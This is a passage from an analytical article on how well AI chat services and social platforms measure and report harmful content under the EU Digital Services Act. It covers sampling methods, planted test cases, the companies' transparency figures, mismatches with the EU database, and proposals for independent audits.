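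Reviewers' mistakes make the estimated violation rate less accurate. If they wrongly label one in a thousand harmless chats as a violation, they will add about ten false violations to the three real ones in a sample of about 10,000 chats. A second reviewer should therefore check every chat that the first one labels harmful.

Random sampling does not work for harms as rare as one chat in a million, because a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none. The team can then say with 95% confidence only that prevalence is below about 0.03%, which allows for up to 30,000 threats a day when the true number is 100. To expect even three threats, the team would have to read three million chats, which would take about 330 reviewers a year.

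### Stratified samples and planted cases

In stratified sampling, a team divides the chats into groups and reads a larger share of the chats in groups where it expects more harm. Suppose 100 million chats contain 30,000 violations, and 27,000 of these are among the million chats with the highest classifier scores. The team reads 5,000 random chats from that million and 5,000 from the other 99 million, scales up each result to the size of its group, and adds the two. The standard error of its estimate is about 8,000 violations, compared with about 17,000 if it had read 10,000 chats chosen at random from all 100 million.

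The team learns mostly about harm that its classifier already recognises. It would expect to find 135 violations in the high-scoring group, but probably none of the 3,000 in the low-scoring group. If it did find one there, that single chat would add almost 20,000 to the estimated number of violations.

Planted test cases work for rare harms too. Staff write conversations in which the user is clearly planning violence, run them through the live system from ordinary-looking accounts, and count how many it flags. If it flags 170 of 200, recall on these cases is 85%, with an interval from 79% to 90%. Staff can also leave the planted cases in the review queue to measure how many the reviewers wrongly dismiss, although 200 cases would take about 33 hours of reviewers' time.

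This method is limited because staff can plant only the threats they can imagine. A system may catch 85% of invented threats but a much smaller share of real ones, which are often vaguer and spread over several weeks. Outsiders can also use the method, as CCDH did when it tested OpenAI's reporting form with its 20 reports from a fictional 13-year-old, without any access to the company's data.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report in the EU

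The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish figures on their moderation at least once a year. Very large platforms and search engines must do so twice a year, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. The European Commission's list of required contents includes the number of items taken down and the error rate of automated systems. Since July 2025, companies have had to use a common template that software can read.

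OpenAI and Anthropic publish their figures in spreadsheets, each with a short explanatory document. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers EU users of five services: ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. The list does not include the API or Sora 2.

OpenAI's counting rules limit what a reader can learn from the numbers. The company counts removing an item and closing the account behind it as two actions. It lists user reports under the reason the user chose, even if a reviewer found a different violation. If users file 400 reports of violent chats and reviewers decide that 300 of them concern fraud, the table still shows 400 reports of violence.

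The median response times can be especially misleading. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians and ignores how many reports each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory has 10 reports with a median of 1 hour, another has 20 with a median of 2 hours, and a third has 5,000 with a median of 90 hours. The category's published median would be 2 hours, although nearly all the reports are in the third subcategory.

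A company can also report a low count of illegal content because it checks content against its own terms before the law. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said it considered the law only if reported content didn't break its terms. It therefore recorded everything it found on its own initiative as a breach of terms, even if some of it was also illegal.

Anthropic's report covers May to December 2025 and includes only the Claude.ai features that the law covers. Its explanatory document doesn't name those features, so readers can't tell from it whether a ban over a private chat would count. Anthropic also says that the template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

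The two companies' worldwide transparency pages are easier to read but contain no estimate of prevalence or recall. Anthropic splits its child abuse reports by detection method, with about 84% from hash matching and 13% from a classifier for new material. These percentages show how much each tool found, but not how much both missed.

### Why high accuracy says little about missed harm

TikTok publishes more about its automated systems than the AI companies do on their transparency pages. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 and an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%. For the second half, the company reported 112 million removals, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The newer total includes comments for the first time, so the increase doesn't mean that TikTok became four times as strict.

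TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and the company later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. The remaining 2.4% would be about 2.5 million mistaken removals in six months. These percentages exclude violations that nobody found.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost always high when harm is rare. If 1,000 videos in a million break the rules, a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but has a recall of zero.

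Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The figures also give a clue to how each platform tested its systems. If accuracy, precision and recall all come from one test, then

harmful share of the test = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

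The last column of the table applies this formula to four of the platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Harmful share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | More than 100%, which is impossible |

TikTok probably calculated its recall mainly from content it already knew to be violating, since ordinary TikTok traffic is not 96% harmful. This fits the other description of the 93.8% as the automated share of violations. A harmful video that neither software nor people noticed would not affect that figure.

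Facebook seems to have tested on material in which harm was rare, as it is in real traffic. Its recall of 52% looks much worse than TikTok's but may better indicate how much harm goes undetected. A regulator who ranked platforms by these figures could reward the one with the easiest test.

YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% is hard to believe. The company took about 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative, nearly all after automated detection. If those were 0.15% of all violations, there would have been about 20 billion violations in the EU in six months. YouTube more likely used an unusual definition or made a mistake in its filing. Snapchat must have combined results from several tests, because its three figures can't come from a single one.

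### Do the reports match the EU's database?

Platforms must also send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public EU database. The statements and the reports should describe the same activity, which gives outsiders a way to check one against the other. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with 630 million statements from the same six months. These are their counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

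| Platform | In the platform's report | In the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |

For actions that followed users' reports of illegal content, Snapchat's mismatch was in the opposite direction, with about 3,000 in its report and 1.8 million in the database. Some statements also arrived late. The law requires platforms to file them "without undue delay", but the median delay was 18 days at TikTok and 31 days at X.

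Part of the explanation is that companies label the same event differently. When a user reports a post that breaks a platform's rules but not the law, the template doesn't make clear whether removing it counts as the platform's own initiative. In *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*, Maynard found that most large platforms put almost everything under their own initiative, while X labelled all its database entries as responses to notifications. Even careful readers of these filings can reach different totals. Maynard counts 11.3 million own-initiative actions for Snapchat, while Trujillo and colleagues count 19.8 million.

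The two systems also count slightly different things, since one statement can cover several restrictions. That could explain part of a gap like TikTok's, but hardly YouTube's, which is more than a hundredfold. It can't explain Facebook's, because Facebook's count is higher in the database than in its report. The mismatches don't prove that any platform hid decisions. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that at X, separate teams produce the two sets of data.

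A common reporting template doesn't help much if companies count differently. The research therefore suggests that the European Commission is too optimistic in arguing that the template makes it easy to compare how many decisions platforms take on subjects such as scams. Comparing one company's figures over time is safer, as long as the company doesn't change its definitions.

AI companies' figures may be even harder to check. The duty to file statements applies to online platforms, and a private chat may not count as part of one. If it doesn't, a ban over a chat leaves no entry in the database to compare with the company's report.

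### OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised a new report on violence prevention and other safety issues. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, OpenAI has said that it will include:

- how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to harm
- how effective its safeguards are
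- anonymised examples of violence-related harm
- new safeguards and policy changes
- "relevant data to support these findings"

OpenAI has not said which data it considers relevant. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or the error rate of the system that estimates users' ages.

The report could therefore consist mostly of descriptions and well-chosen examples. It would be much more useful if OpenAI published how many cases its software flagged, how many its reviewers dismissed and what police found after each referral. An estimate of recall would be worth including even with a very wide margin of error, if OpenAI explained how it drew the sample. The company should also settle its definitions in the first edition so that readers can compare later editions with it.

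### The case for outside audits

A company chooses its own definitions, tests and examples, and it has a commercial interest in looking safe. Outside auditors could draw a new sample, relabel the chats and check whether the published figures are accurate. The law now requires an independent audit at least once a year for ChatGPT's search service, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI must also respond to the auditor's recommendations. But lawyers disagree about how far the new duties apply to private chats.

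In the 2024–25 round of audits of social platforms, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, especially on complaint handling, according to the accounting firm KPMG. This is some evidence that auditors don't simply approve whatever they see, even though the companies they examine pay them.

Researchers are another possible check. The law lets vetted researchers request internal data to study risks to society as a whole. Other researchers are entitled only to publicly accessible data, as Tech Policy Press explains, and that data is of little help in studying private conversations.

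The strongest objection is that an auditor who reads a random sample of chats is one more stranger with access to private conversations. Auditors can largely avoid this problem in two ways. They can plant their own test cases, which contain no users' private information. They can also reread cases that the company's reviewers have already opened and dismissed, which exposes no additional users' chats to human readers.

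Rereading dismissed cases would also test decisions like the one OpenAI made before Tumbler Ridge. Suppose auditors reread 400 dismissed cases and conclude that reviewers should have escalated 8. The estimated error rate would be 2%, with an interval from about 1% to 4%, which is precise enough to act on. Rereading would not find threats that the software never flagged, so auditors would also need planted cases.

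Companies also have a legitimate security concern about publishing detailed results. If a report revealed that a classifier caught 95% of malware requests in English but 40% in Vietnamese, attackers would know which language to use. An auditor could give the full results to the company and the regulator, and publish the details once engineers had fixed the weakness. Until then, the public would have to trust the auditor, which is better than trusting the company alone.

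OpenAI has already accepted outsiders in a similarly sensitive area. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how the organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The stated scope doesn't include decisions about users, such as bans and referrals. But if outsiders can safely examine the monitoring of unreleased models, a similar arrangement should work for reviewing a few hundred dismissed cases with the users' names removed.
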